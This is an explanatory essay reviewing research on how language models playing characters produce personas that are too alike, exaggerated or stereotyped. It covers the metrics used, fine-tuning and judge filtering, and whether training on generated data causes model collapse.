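*CoMPosT* (2023), a study of caricature in model simulations, defines caricature as exaggerating the characteristics that set a subject apart, beyond what a meaningful response to the situation needs. This exaggeration makes the subject easier to recognise. If Rennie brought up the lamp, salt water and doctors in every reply, he would be a caricature, but he would still be easy to tell apart from the seamstress Moira Tait. When the exaggerated traits belong to a group, however, caricature and homogenisation can occur together, because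 every retired keeper is given the same traits. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) distinguishes misportraying a group, which is getting its typical member wrong, from flattening it, which is making all its members typical. The study tests for both with four models and 3,200 participants across 16 demographic identities.

Researchers use the term mode collapse loosely. Here it means that a model gives nearly the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, as when a developer asks a hundred times for "a lighthouse keeper" and gets a hundred terse widowers. *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term persona collapse for a different failure, in which a model receives many different profiles that should lead to different behaviour but behaves in much the same way for all of them.

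Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured sameness on single prompts. They took 100 open-ended requests that users had made to chatbots and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. Asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river and, less often, a weaver. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical in meaning. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two versions of Qwen wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

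The similarity figures are hard to interpret. Randomly paired answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but most of those pairs answered different requests, and any two descriptions of the same phone case will have a lot in common. The right comparison would be the similarity between different people's answers to the same request. The metaphors are better evidence, since time can be compared to a great many things. No model in this experiment was playing a character, so the results don't measure persona collapse. They do suggest that a developer who uses a different generator for each character may get less variety than expected.

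### Measuring the shape of a population

Xiao and colleagues drew 2,000 random combinations of 26 attributes, including age, country, occupation, hobbies, criminal record and a level for each of the Big Five personality traits. They removed 856 that were incomplete or impossible, such as a five-year-old accountant, and kept 1,144. Eight models then played every profile as they answered a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, judged 131 moral dilemmas and introduced themselves three times. For comparison, the team had questionnaire answers from 2,058 Americans.

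Each set of 44 answers is a point in a space with 44 dimensions, one for each item. The team measured how well the characters' points fill the region that the people's points occupy. To calculate coverage, they draw a sphere around each person that just reaches the person's k-th nearest neighbour among the other people, and count the share of spheres that contain at least one character:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{N_h}\sum_{j=1}^{N_h}\mathbb{1}\left[\,d(x_j, G) \le r_k(x_j)\,\right]$$

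Here N_h is the number of people, x_j is the point for person j, r_k is the radius of that person's sphere, and d is the distance from x_j to the nearest character in G, the set of the model's characters. The bracket counts as 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the questionnaire had one item and five people had answered 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the sphere around each person's answer has a radius of 1. If a model answered 3 for every character, its answers would fall in the spheres around 2, 3 and 4, so its coverage would be 0.6 even though its characters were all the same. Coverage therefore needs to be used alongside other measures.

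The Hopkins statistic shows whether the characters sit in piles. The program picks m characters at random, and also m random points in the region that the characters occupy. If w is the distance from a chosen character to the nearest other character, and u the distance from a random point to the nearest character, then

$$H = \frac{\sum u}{\sum u + \sum w}$$

When characters are scattered irregularly, the two kinds of distance are about equal and H is near 0.5. When they form tight clusters, w is small, and u is large because most random points fall in the empty space between clusters. At H = 0.9, the random points are on average nine times as far from a character as the characters are from each other.

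Local dimension estimates how many independent ways there are for a character to differ from those most like it. On a line, doubling the search distance doubles the number of neighbours. On a flat surface it quadruples the number, and in ten dimensions it multiplies it by about a thousand, so most of the neighbours lie near the outer edge. If r₁ to r_k are the distances from one character to its k nearest neighbours, the estimate is

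$$\text{LID} = -\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k-1}\log\frac{r_\ell}{r_k}\right)^{-1}$$

With three neighbours at distances 4, 6 and 8, the logarithms are −0.69 and −0.29. Their average is −0.49, which gives an estimate of about 2, the dimension of a surface. With neighbours at 7.2, 7.6 and 8, the estimate is about 13.

The last measure takes one questionnaire item at a time and counts how many of its five answers the population effectively uses. If p_c is the share of characters who choose answer c, the count is

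$$E = \frac{1}{\sum_c p_c^2}$$

The effective number of answers is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares of each answer. It is 1 when everyone gives the same answer and 5 when all five answers are equally common. The model CoSER-Llama-8B chose the middle answer 83.7% of the time and otherwise only the two extremes. If the extremes had 8.15% each, the squared shares would be 0.701, 0.007 and 0.007, which add up to 0.714 and give an effective number of 1/0.714, or about 1.4 out of 5. The model's reported average over the 44 items is 1.36.

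### What the eight models did

The table gives the questionnaire results. Fidelity is the rank correlation between the trait levels in the profiles and the questionnaire scores. The trait gap is the difference in scores, in standard deviations, between characters assigned a high level of a trait and those assigned a low one. The table lists each trained model below the model it came from: CoSER-Llama-8B below Llama-3.1-8B, and CoSER-Qwen-32B and HER-32B below Qwen3-32B. Coverage is defined so that people have a value of 1.

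| | Coverage | Effective answers | Hopkins | Local dimension | Fidelity | Trait gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 3.69 | 0.57 | 14.4 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 3.36 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 0.92 | 7.8 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B | 0.16 | 1.36 | 0.91 | 4.6 | 0.80 | 4.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 3.23 | 0.70 | 5.1 | 0.94 | 13.7 |
| CoSER-Qwen-32B | 0.56 | 2.35 | 0.72 | 4.6 | 0.92 | 9.6 |
| HER-32B | 0.38 | 3.58 | 0.65 | 6.8 | 0.93 | 11.0 |
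| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.44 | 3.02 | 0.68 | 5.8 | 0.92 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 2.98 | 0.71 | 7.3 | 0.81 | 4.2 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her | 0.06 | 4.49 | 0.50 | 22.3 | 0.41 | 1.1 |

Seven of the eight models produced characters who cluster more than people do, differ in fewer dimensions and use fewer of the available answers. MiniMax-M2-Her was the exception on all three measures and would look like the best model if coverage were ignored. However, its characters lie almost entirely outside the region where people are found and follow their profiles only loosely, which is much the same pattern that random answers would produce. Qwen3-4B had the highest coverage, but its local dimension was only half the human one.

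Adding profiles did not help. Xiao and colleagues recalculated the measures on random subsets of 50 to 1,100 profiles. As the subsets grew, the models gained little coverage or local dimension, and their Hopkins statistics moved further from 0.5. The team concludes that collections such as Persona Hub, with its billion personas, will not solve the problem through size. That extrapolates far beyond 1,100 profiles, but the curves show no sign that the gap would close.

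Some of the clustering comes from the profiles, which rate each personality trait as low, neutral or high, whereas real people vary continuously. A model that followed the profiles exactly would therefore still produce clusters. The team partly addresses this with a second population, which Qwen3-32B generated from profiles of the 2,058 real people. On a two-dimensional map of the answers, the real people were spread evenly, while the model's versions of them formed separate clusters. Such maps can exaggerate gaps, so the table's measures would be useful for this population too.

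### When following the profile exaggerates it

The five models with fidelity above 0.9 all had trait gaps of more than 7 standard deviations. Xiao and colleagues compare this with the gaps of 0.1 to 0.5 that psychologists usually find between groups of people, and with a convention under which a gap of 2 is "huge". But those groups are defined by something other than the trait, such as sex, while these characters are grouped by the trait itself. If people were sorted into thirds by extraversion score, and the scores followed a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds would be about 4 standard deviations apart. By that standard, Qwen3-4B's gap is about normal, but the five most faithful models still exaggerate the differences, and Qwen3-32B's gap is more than three times as large as it would be in people.

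A gap this wide also means that characters on the same level hardly differ. Suppose Rennie's profile gives him low agreeableness. A model can most easily score well on fidelity by having him, and every other disagreeable character, strongly reject every statement about kindness. A real man like him might say that he is rude to strangers but considerate to a few people he has known for forty years. Rewarding a generator for matching trait levels could therefore remove the variety within each level, though nobody in this study trained a model on such a reward. MiniMax-M2-Her shows that ignoring the profile does not solve the problem either.

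### Moral dilemmas and self-introductions

A model's ranking on the personality questionnaire was a poor predictor of its results on the other tasks. CoSER-Llama-8B had the most clustered personality results but used the widest range of answers to the moral dilemmas, an effective 4.27 out of 5. Qwen3-4B had the best coverage on personality but used an effective range of only 1.20 answers on the dilemmas, and on 17 of the 131 it gave all 1,144 characters the same answer.

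It is doubtful that CoSER-Llama-8B's characters hold a wide range of moral views. Political ideology, which the profiles specify, explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers. With four political positions and 1,144 characters, random answers would give about 0.3% on average. The prompt may be responsible, since it told the model to judge as "an impartial, third-person observer", which encourages it to set the character's convictions aside. The dilemmas also had no human comparison, and each character answered each one only once, so the researchers couldn't distinguish stable opinions from chance. The reversal does show that variety on a personality test doesn't reliably predict variety elsewhere.

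The self-introductions are more informative because each character wrote three, so the team could calculate how much of the variation in features such as vocabulary and hedging lay between characters and how much lay between one character's own attempts. Qwen3-4B had the highest share between characters, at 51%, but it also relied most on stock openings. Once names and numbers were removed, 13.6% of its introductions began with the same sentence. MiniMax-M2-Her's share was 17%. Its characters often acted out a scene instead of introducing themselves, and three introductions by one character differed almost as much as introductions by three different characters.

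Counting different openings does not detect templates later in the text. Llama-3.1-8B varied its first sentences about as much as Qwen3-30B-A3B did, but then followed the same eleven-part sequence, from greeting, name and age, through hobbies and religion, to a closing recap. The paper compares two electricians in their sixties, one written by each model. Llama's character, Pierre, is a non-binary person in France who goes through work, blood pressure, education, gardening and politics in turn. Qwen's character, who lives in Chennai and goes by Eli, talks about his father, the husband he lost to cancer and an arrest twenty years ago. Both introductions are faithful to their profiles, but only Eli's would be hard to reuse for another character.

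The introductions also tended to leave out some attributes. On average, 89% mentioned the character's gender and 86% the country, but only 30% mentioned age and 23% social class. A program detected these mentions by keyword, and the gender figure is probably too high. For non-binary characters, for example, it counted words like "their", which appear in almost any text of several paragraphs. The low figure for class is more reliable, because ambiguous keywords such as "modest" would raise it. However, the program would miss class that a model suggested only through a job or a neighbourhood.

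### What training on characters changed

The table compares Llama-3.1-8B with CoSER-Llama-8B, the same model fine-tuned on characters from literature. After fine-tuning, coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.16, the Hopkins statistic rose from 0.69 to 0.91, and effective answers dropped from 3.36 to 1.36. The trait gap became less extreme, but fidelity also fell, so the characters became more alike.

The test itself may explain part of this drop. A model fine-tuned on scenes from novels has had little recent practice choosing a number from 1 to 5, so one that mostly chooses 3 may have become worse at answering questionnaires as well as at playing different characters. However, its answers to the dilemmas ranged widely on the same kind of scale, which is evidence against a general loss of that skill. In the self-introductions, its most common opening appeared in 20.5% of the texts, up from 2.9% before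 training, although the local dimension of the texts as a whole increased.

The second comparison starts from Qwen3-32B. After similar fine-tuning, coverage fell from 0.64 to 0.56 and effective answers from 3.23 to 2.35. HER-32B, which had both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for role-play, had a coverage of 0.38. Xiao and colleagues trained the fine-tuned model themselves to approximate HER-32B before its reinforcement learning, so the fall from 0.56 to 0.38 may also reflect differences in the fine-tuning. HER-32B was closer to people than the original Qwen3-32B in clustering, local dimension and range of answers. Its characters varied more, but in directions in which people rarely vary.

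Fine-tuning two chat models on characters narrowed the population that each could play, at least on a personality questionnaire. This can't be attributed to model-written dialogue alone, because the training data came partly from novels. The result also doesn't show what effect the original chat training had already had, because all the models in the study had been through it. The team left out base models because they can't reliably follow an instruction to play someone.

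The comparison with Americans is also flawed because the profiles are random combinations of attributes, not a sample of Americans, and include people from India, Nigeria and Brazil. Even a model that played every profile perfectly would not reach a coverage of 1. Xiao and colleagues argue that a worldwide sample would be even harder for the models to cover, and they may be right. The before-and-after differences are more reliable than the distance from the human figures, since both models in each pair played the same profiles.

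### Whether more detailed profiles help

In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) found that adding detail to profiles made characters less distinct inside several open models, although a fuller profile should leave the model fewer gaps to fill. They began with profiles that gave only age and gender, then added attributes such as education, decision-making style and background. At each stage they asked the characters about matters such as advertising and lifestyle, averaged the model's internal activity over each character's answers, and measured the distance between these averages. In the chat version of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average distance fell from 14.4 to 5.9. Prompt length did not explain the fall, because expanding the same attributes into a 2,000-token narrative had no consistent effect.

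The distance between characters also shrank in base models, but by less than in chat models. It fell by about 35% in the base version of the Qwen model and 59% in the chat version, and by 29% in the base version of a Llama model and 55% in its chat version. Chat training therefore seems to strengthen a tendency already present after pre-training. However, these are distances in internal activity, and two characters could be close on that measure and still say noticeably different things.

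Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested behaviour by checking whether groups of people who disagree strongly about politics, moral dilemmas or website designs also disagree when models play them. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.30. But the test used only pairs of groups that disagreed strongly, and limiting the range this way weakens any correlation, so the result is a poor measure of how much disagreement the models preserve overall.

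Real people's answers allow a more direct check. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built a "twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions. The participants came from the same group that Xiao and colleagues used for comparison. People and twins then took part in 19 new studies, with these results:

| What the model was told | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
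|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale, so a model can score well by always giving a typical answer. The correlation measures whether the twins differ from each other in the same way as the people they are based on. It was somewhat higher for twins built from hundreds of answers than for twins built from 14 facts, but the twins still missed most of the differences between participants. Their answers also varied less than the people's.

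More detailed personas added little variety to the wording of replies either. In *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025) used 100 creative-writing requests and 100 personas from Persona Hub. They shortened each persona to its first clause. For example, "a PR manager with insights into public relations strategy ..." became "a PR manager". Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 answered each request as every persona, in both its full and shortened versions.

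One measure of variety is the compression ratio, the size of a set of texts divided by its size after compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a lower ratio means more variety. With a limit on length, DeepSeek's answers scored 2.29 without a persona, 2.24 with a short persona and 2.20 with the full one. Llama's scored 2.57, 2.51 and 2.51. Adding a persona increased the variety of words slightly, and the extra detail in the full one hardly increased it further. Even without a persona, DeepSeek's answers were more varied than the human writers', which scored 2.51. This shows that a varied vocabulary is weak evidence that the speakers are different people.

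This test wasn't designed to isolate differences between personas. Each set of texts had one answer to each of the 100 requests, so most of the variety came from the subjects. Comparing a hundred personas' answers to the same request would be more sensitive. Kambhatla and colleagues compared the answers that each request received from short and full personas, and found an average similarity of 0.79. They also found that requests are more alike when a model invents them from personas. Two such collections had ratios of 2.84 and 3.20, against 2.58 and 2.47 for two collections written by people. This affects datasets like OpenCharacter's, which took some of its users' questions from Persona Hub.

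### Alike within groups and exaggerated between them

An average over a whole population can hide where the sameness occurs. For *A Tale of Two Identities*, an audit of how models portray race, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 126 people in the United States to describe themselves, their values and an ordinary day. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 then answered the same questions as invented counterparts of these people, producing 1,512 personas. Some prompts gave only the person's race, while the fullest also gave age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status.

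The team looked for words that set each group apart from the White personas. These included "abuela", "salsa" and "heritage" for Hispanic personas, and "immigrant" and "kimchi" for Asian ones. The distinctive words for White personas included "hiking" and "straightforward". Such words appeared even when the prompt gave a full profile. The Asian participants' own distinctive words were mostly ones like "learning", "patient" and "student", though they also included "anime" and "math". The generated texts were also more cheerful. Those for Hispanic personas scored 0.81 for positive sentiment, compared with 0.48 for the Hispanic participants.

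Personas within a racial group were more alike than the human participants in that group. When the prompts gave only race, Asian personas scored 1.11 on the team's measure of variety in meaning and Asian participants 1.86, while White personas scored 1.68 and White participants 1.92. Every Asian persona from a given model had the same instruction in these prompts, so part of the sameness is mode collapse on a single prompt rather than a failure to keep different profiles apart. The better evidence of homogenisation comes from prompts with full profiles, where the personas' overall score for all groups was 1.71, still below the human 1.91.

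Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report a much higher "novelty" score for minority personas than for people, and take this to show that models exaggerate the differences between groups. But they calculate the score as the difference between the variety within a group and the variety in the whole collection. A group whose members are unusually alike will therefore score high even if it isn't far from any other group, which leaves the vocabulary as the evidence for exaggeration.

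Training dialogues with this pattern would pass some checks for distinctness. A program that compared a Hispanic grandmother with a White hiker would find them very different, and the average distance between characters might seem acceptable. The loss would show up only in a comparison of two Hispanic grandmothers whose profiles gave them different tempers and lives.

### Telling characters apart in dialogue

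Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires and short essays. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot on real dialogues. The pilot tested nine models in text, including GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The models played eight kinds of customer, such as an anxious inquirer, a frustrated complainer and a vague storyteller, in conversations with five customer-service agents. Each customer's profile used the usual adjectives, motives and sample phrases.

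A program then compared the customers' turns by their short sequences of letters, which reflect spelling, word endings and small words such as "the" more than subject matter. The score is the probability that two conversations by the same customer are more alike than two by different customers, so it should be about 0.5 if the program can't distinguish the customers. By style, the program could barely distinguish an anxious customer from an angry one. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 0.57, while GPT-5-mini scored 0.45 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.42.

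The study design can explain the scores below 0.5, which would otherwise suggest that customers resembled others more than themselves. Each customer went through the same five scenarios once, so two conversations by the same customer always had different scenarios, while a fifth of the pairs by different customers shared one, along with its names and details. This lowers the score slightly for every model, so the true separation is probably somewhat better than measured, though still weak.

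When the profiles instead specified how often a customer should hedge, use filler words or write in capitals, and included rules against sounding like an assistant, scores for the GPT and Claude models rose to between 0.59 and 0.67. Gemini's hardly changed. Customers defined by what they leave out, such as the busy multitasker, were still hard to identify, and in most models the social chatterbox and the vague storyteller merged into one talkative person. Some of the added features were formulaic, such as an "um" at the start of sentence after sentence.

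A measure based on letters responds to this kind of surface habit. If each of the hundred villagers at Skerry Head had his own spelling and filler word, the program would easily tell them apart, even if they all comforted a visitor in the same way.

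## Whether self-generated data narrows the next model

If a generator's characters are too alike, a student trained on its dialogues may become narrower as well, and may later write dialogues for another student. The worry can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The characters that a generator writes vary less than the ones the developer wants.
2. Fine-tuning copies this reduced variety into the student.
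3. LLM judges that filter the dialogues remove some of the unusual replies that remain.
4. When the student writes the next dataset, the losses compound.

If all four hold, each model will play a narrower range of characters than the one before. The risk should be greatest with self-generated data, because the model trains on its own habits without data from another source to correct them.

A toy calculation shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that in a set of human-written dialogues, 60% of the villagers at Skerry Head are terse, 30% are talkative and 10% are sly. A model trained on this set favours whatever is common, and writes each type in proportion to its old share s raised to the power 1.5:

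$$s_i' = \frac{s_i^{1.5}}{\sum_j s_j^{1.5}}$$

The three powers are 0.465, 0.164 and 0.032, which add up to 0.661. Dividing each by this total gives new shares of 70.3%, 24.9% and 4.8%. The next model learns from the new set and repeats the process. The table tracks the percentage of villagers who are sly.

| Round | All dialogues generated | Half generated, half original human dialogues |
|---|---|---|
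| Start | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 6.2 |

If half the data is human, the share levels off at about 6%, because the human half alone supplies 5%. These figures are only an illustration, because nobody has measured the exponent for characters. With an exponent of 1, the shares would change only by chance.

### Where the sameness starts

The claim that generators write characters who are too alike has the most direct support, since seven of the eight models that Xiao and colleagues tested clustered more than people do. A common explanation is that chat training causes the sameness. If so, a developer could avoid it by generating dialogues with a base model, which has only been pre-trained.

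Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that the sameness already exists in base models. They first collected 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from four open models at successive stages of chat training. After the first stage, fine-tuning on examples, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7. Preference training and reinforcement learning raised that similarity only a little.

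They then asked base models to complete a metaphor. Llama 3.1 gave varied answers to the prompt "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", including a rubber band and a worm. When they put "Sure! Happy to help." before the prompt, 87% of Llama 3.1's answers compared time to a river. With the same addition, two other base models compared time to a thief in 85% and 76% of their answers.

The evidence covers only metaphors on five topics and includes no comparison with people, many of whom would also call time a thief. Recent base models have probably also been trained on a good deal of text written by chat models, so an opening in the style of a cheerful assistant may lead them to produce an assistant's clichés. Fortier and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the other models.

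Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, are more hopeful about base models. They compared how well the base and chat versions of seven models wrote a person's next turn in five collections of real conversations, from Reddit threads to chats with AI models. One of their measures was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model seems to be choosing between. If a model writes as people do, human text should be about as predictable to it as its own. Human text was nearly as predictable to the base models as their own text, but much less predictable to the chat models than their own, which was very predictable to them.

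The two studies are compatible if the sameness depends on what comes before the reply. Kang and colleagues gave base models the conversation in its natural layout, and the metaphors also varied until the prompt sounded like an assistant. Most generators of role-play dialogues are instruction-following chat models that write in the assistant's slot, which is less favourable to variety. A base model might give Donald Rennie's neighbours more varied voices, but it may also wander off the subject or lose track of what a speaker wants, as Kang and colleagues acknowledge.

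### What fine-tuning passes on

A student model's training loss is lowest when it reproduces the variety in its data exactly. In practice, student models reproduce that variety less evenly, as Fortier and colleagues found when they fine-tuned the base Llama model on just under 1,000 examples. These included 30 metaphors on subjects other than the five being studied, which taught the model the format and revealed its usual comparison for most of the five topics. In further runs, the team added a single metaphor for each topic.

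When the metaphor added for fine-tuning used the model's favourite comparison, 48% to 92% of the model's answers used that comparison afterwards. For its sixth favourite, the share was 1% to 12%. The model did not adopt comparisons with food, such as time as a sandwich, at all. The paper concludes that fine-tuning can amplify sameness but not introduce it. If so, a narrow student model would have been narrow even without the generator's data.

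That conclusion is too strong for role-play data. A single example among nearly a thousand has little influence, and the model did learn the sandwich when the team repeated it five to seven times. A generator's habit can recur in thousands of dialogues. However, an unusual voice that occurs only once may leave no trace, while a familiar one becomes more common. This is some reason to expect an exponent above 1 in the toy calculation, but the evidence comes only from metaphors.

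The results for characters are mixed. Training two chat models on characters, some of them from novels, narrowed the populations they could play. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) describes two small chat models fine-tuned on social media posts and dialogues labelled by personality. Neither became better at playing different personalities, but the Qwen model's wording became more varied.

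### One generator, several generators or people

Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, compared these sources directly, although not for role-play. They started with Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 questions and tasks with answers written by people. They had one Llama model answer the same prompts, and then had four models from different companies share the work. They fine-tuned two sizes of Llama on each version. An unmodified copy of the same Llama then measured the perplexity of the students' answers to new questions:

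| Who wrote the training answers | 8B student | 70B student |
|---|---|---|
| (No further training) | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| The same Llama model | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on self-generated answers made the student models slightly more predictable after one round. Using four generators reversed this change but closed less than a tenth of the gap between self-generated and human data. Perplexity is an imperfect measure of variety because the unmodified Llama assigns higher perplexity to any text unlike its own, including text with mistakes.

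Human training answers scored 89 and model answers 80 on a scale where 100 means that no two answers share any phrases. Length may explain some of the difference, since the models wrote about three times as much and so had more chances to repeat a phrase. Variety of meaning was almost equal, at 0.97 for people and 0.95 for models. Schaffelder and Gatt think this is because factual questions lead everyone to similar content. Characters written by models might lose more variety, since two villagers asked about the same storm have good reason to answer differently.

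Some role-play datasets already use several generators. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025) describes one with 16,888 dialogues and 1,108 characters, in which six models wrote replies. It is used to train reward models, which score replies for how well they fit the character and how engaging they are. If a reward model always gives one manner of speaking the highest scores, training on those scores could reduce the six models' styles to one. Jiang and colleagues also found that different chat models tend to give similar answers to begin with.

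### What a judge removes

Suppose a generator writes 100 replies for the character Rennie, 90 of them typical and 10 unusual but still faithful. A judge passes 80% of the typical replies and 40% of the unusual ones. The filtered set then has 72 typical replies and 4 unusual ones, so the unusual share falls from 10% to about 5%.

It is uncertain whether judges treat unusual replies this way. Schaffelder and Gatt had Llama judges choose between summaries of news articles, some written by people and some by four models. Their score for bias towards model-written text is 0 if the judge has no preference and can't exceed 0.625 with this set of pairings. The 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 0.620, so it almost always preferred the model's summary. Quality may explain part of this, because the human summaries are terse newspaper highlights. But fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter judge on human-written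 answers removed its bias entirely, which suggests that familiarity also matters. The larger judge kept most of its bias after the same training.

A filter doesn't have to reduce variety. In Kang and colleagues' tandem model, a base model writes several candidates for a person's next turn and a chat model picks one without rewording it. This gave the best combination of accuracy and variety in their tests. The candidates came from a varied source, and the chat model only chose which one suited the conversation. KuaiRP's reward increased variety of wording by rejecting repeated sentences.

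Keeping only the replies that a judge scores 5 out of 5 carries a greater risk of narrowing the next model, especially if the judge gives polite, complete answers the highest scores. Nobody seems to have measured how much variety such a filter removes from a role-play dataset.

### Repeated training and model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the fear of compounding losses widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They point out that even a perfect copier would lose rare content, because every dataset is a finite sample. If one dialogue in a thousand features a smuggler, a random sample of 1,000 dialogues has a 37% chance of containing none (0.999^1000). A model trained only on that sample could never write a smuggler, so the loss would be permanent.

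To test this, they fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles and had it write a continuation for every passage. They then trained each later model on the continuations written by the one before it. Later models produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but they also produced some passages that it would never have written. When the team kept 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly. The generation method probably exaggerated the narrowing, because it searched for highly likely continuations instead of drawing them at random.

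Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, replied that new data does not normally replace old data. They trained small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new set of the same size. Error rose with each round when the new set replaced the previous one, but stayed level or fell when they added the new set to all the earlier data.

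A simple statistical model explains the difference. In it, each round fits a straight-line relationship to the previous round's output. When new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When new data is added to the old, round i adds only 1/i² as much, so the total (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ...) never exceeds 1.65 times the first round's error.

This result is less reassuring for rare characters than for average error. When the team repeated the experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved major differences such as gender, but the models stopped drawing glasses and other accessories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote TinyStories, so the experiment shows that accumulation protects whatever was in the first dataset. If all the villagers in that dataset comfort people in the same way, keeping it will preserve the fault.

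Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, made a further objection. They studied a similar straight-line model trained on a fixed mixture of real and generated data. As the dataset grows, the error stops falling at a level of about

$$\zeta \approx p^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\Delta$$

where p is the generated share of the data and tr Δ measures how far the relationship in the generated data differs from the real one. More data with the same mixture can't lower this. The paper stresses that as little as 1% of generated data is enough to set such a limit. But because p is squared, the limit at 1% is a ten-thousandth of what it would be if all the data were generated, and at 50% it is a quarter.

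*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves that, in a simple statistical model, collapse is inevitable when generated data fully replaces real data, but that even 1% of real data changes the outcome. A little real data can prevent endless decline, even though a little generated data still leaves some permanent error. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) likewise reports that accumulating real and generated data avoids collapse but produces a worse model than real data alone.

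Whether the generator's errors are random or systematic matters for characters, because the accumulation proof relies on random errors, which more data averages out. A habit of giving every lonely character a dead spouse is systematic and would not average out. In the toy calculation, if each new set is added to the human dialogues and all the earlier sets, the human share drops to a half, a third and then a quarter. The share of sly villagers falls to 7.4%, 5.9% and 4.9%, and continues to decline slowly. In this case, keeping the human dialogues isn't enough unless their share of the total is also maintained.

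Researchers disagree partly because they define "model collapse" differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one image experiment, error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the catastrophic versions unrealistic because these usually assume that developers delete all their real data after each round. But they regard the loss of rare content as a serious threat, and this is the kind of collapse that matters for characters.

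### How role-play practice differs

Developers usually generate one set of role-play dialogues and train one student on it. In the toy calculation, the figure after one round is 4.8%, a real but far from total loss. However, the generator was often itself trained on model-written text, so a developer's only round may come late in a chain that runs through several companies. People outside those companies can't tell how long the chain is.

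The characters also tend to come from outside the generator. Ditto took them from Wikidata, and the *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* describes choosing characters for a balance of personality, gender, age and style. If a developer asks for ten sly villagers in every hundred, a bias towards terse villagers can't make the sly ones rarer, but the generator can still make all ten sly in the same way. OpenCharacter is less protected against narrowing because models wrote its persona descriptions and profiles as well as the replies.

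Role-play data is worse in another respect than the data in these experiments, because many sets contain no human dialogue to accumulate alongside the generated dialogues. The student still keeps much of what it learnt from human text in pre-training, and a new profile can draw on that. A type of character missing from the fine-tuning data is therefore harder to play, but not necessarily lost.

### When a model grades its own attempts

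Some newer training methods repeat the loop many times within a single run. In on-policy self-distillation, a student model generates several answers to a question. A copy of the same model, the teacher, is given extra information, such as a correct answer, and rates every token the student generated. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) studied the version in which the teacher is given one of the student's own correct answers.

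The correct answer it sees will usually be of the most common kind, and seeing it makes the teacher rate similar answers more highly. Suppose two replies, a and b, are equally good but a was k times as likely before training. The paper shows that the ideal result of this training has the ratio

$$\frac{P(a)}{P(b)} = k\, e^{(m_a - m_b)/(1+\beta)}$$

where m is the average amount by which seeing a sampled answer raises the logarithm of a reply's probability, and β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model. Suppose Rennie can put off a nurse by mentioning the weather or by joking about undertakers, and the weather is three times as likely. If m is 0.7 higher for the weather and β is 0, the ratio rises from 3 to about 6. The ideal result of ordinary reinforcement learning, if it gave both replies the same reward, would leave the ratio at 3.

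The experiments used multiple-choice science questions and path-finding puzzles. For the science questions, the table gives the percentage answered correctly in a single attempt and the percentage answered correctly at least once in sixteen attempts.

| Model and training | One attempt | Sixteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7 | 78.7 |
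| Olmo 3 7B, reinforcement learning | 62.0 | 84.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, self-distillation | 69.1 | 75.5 |

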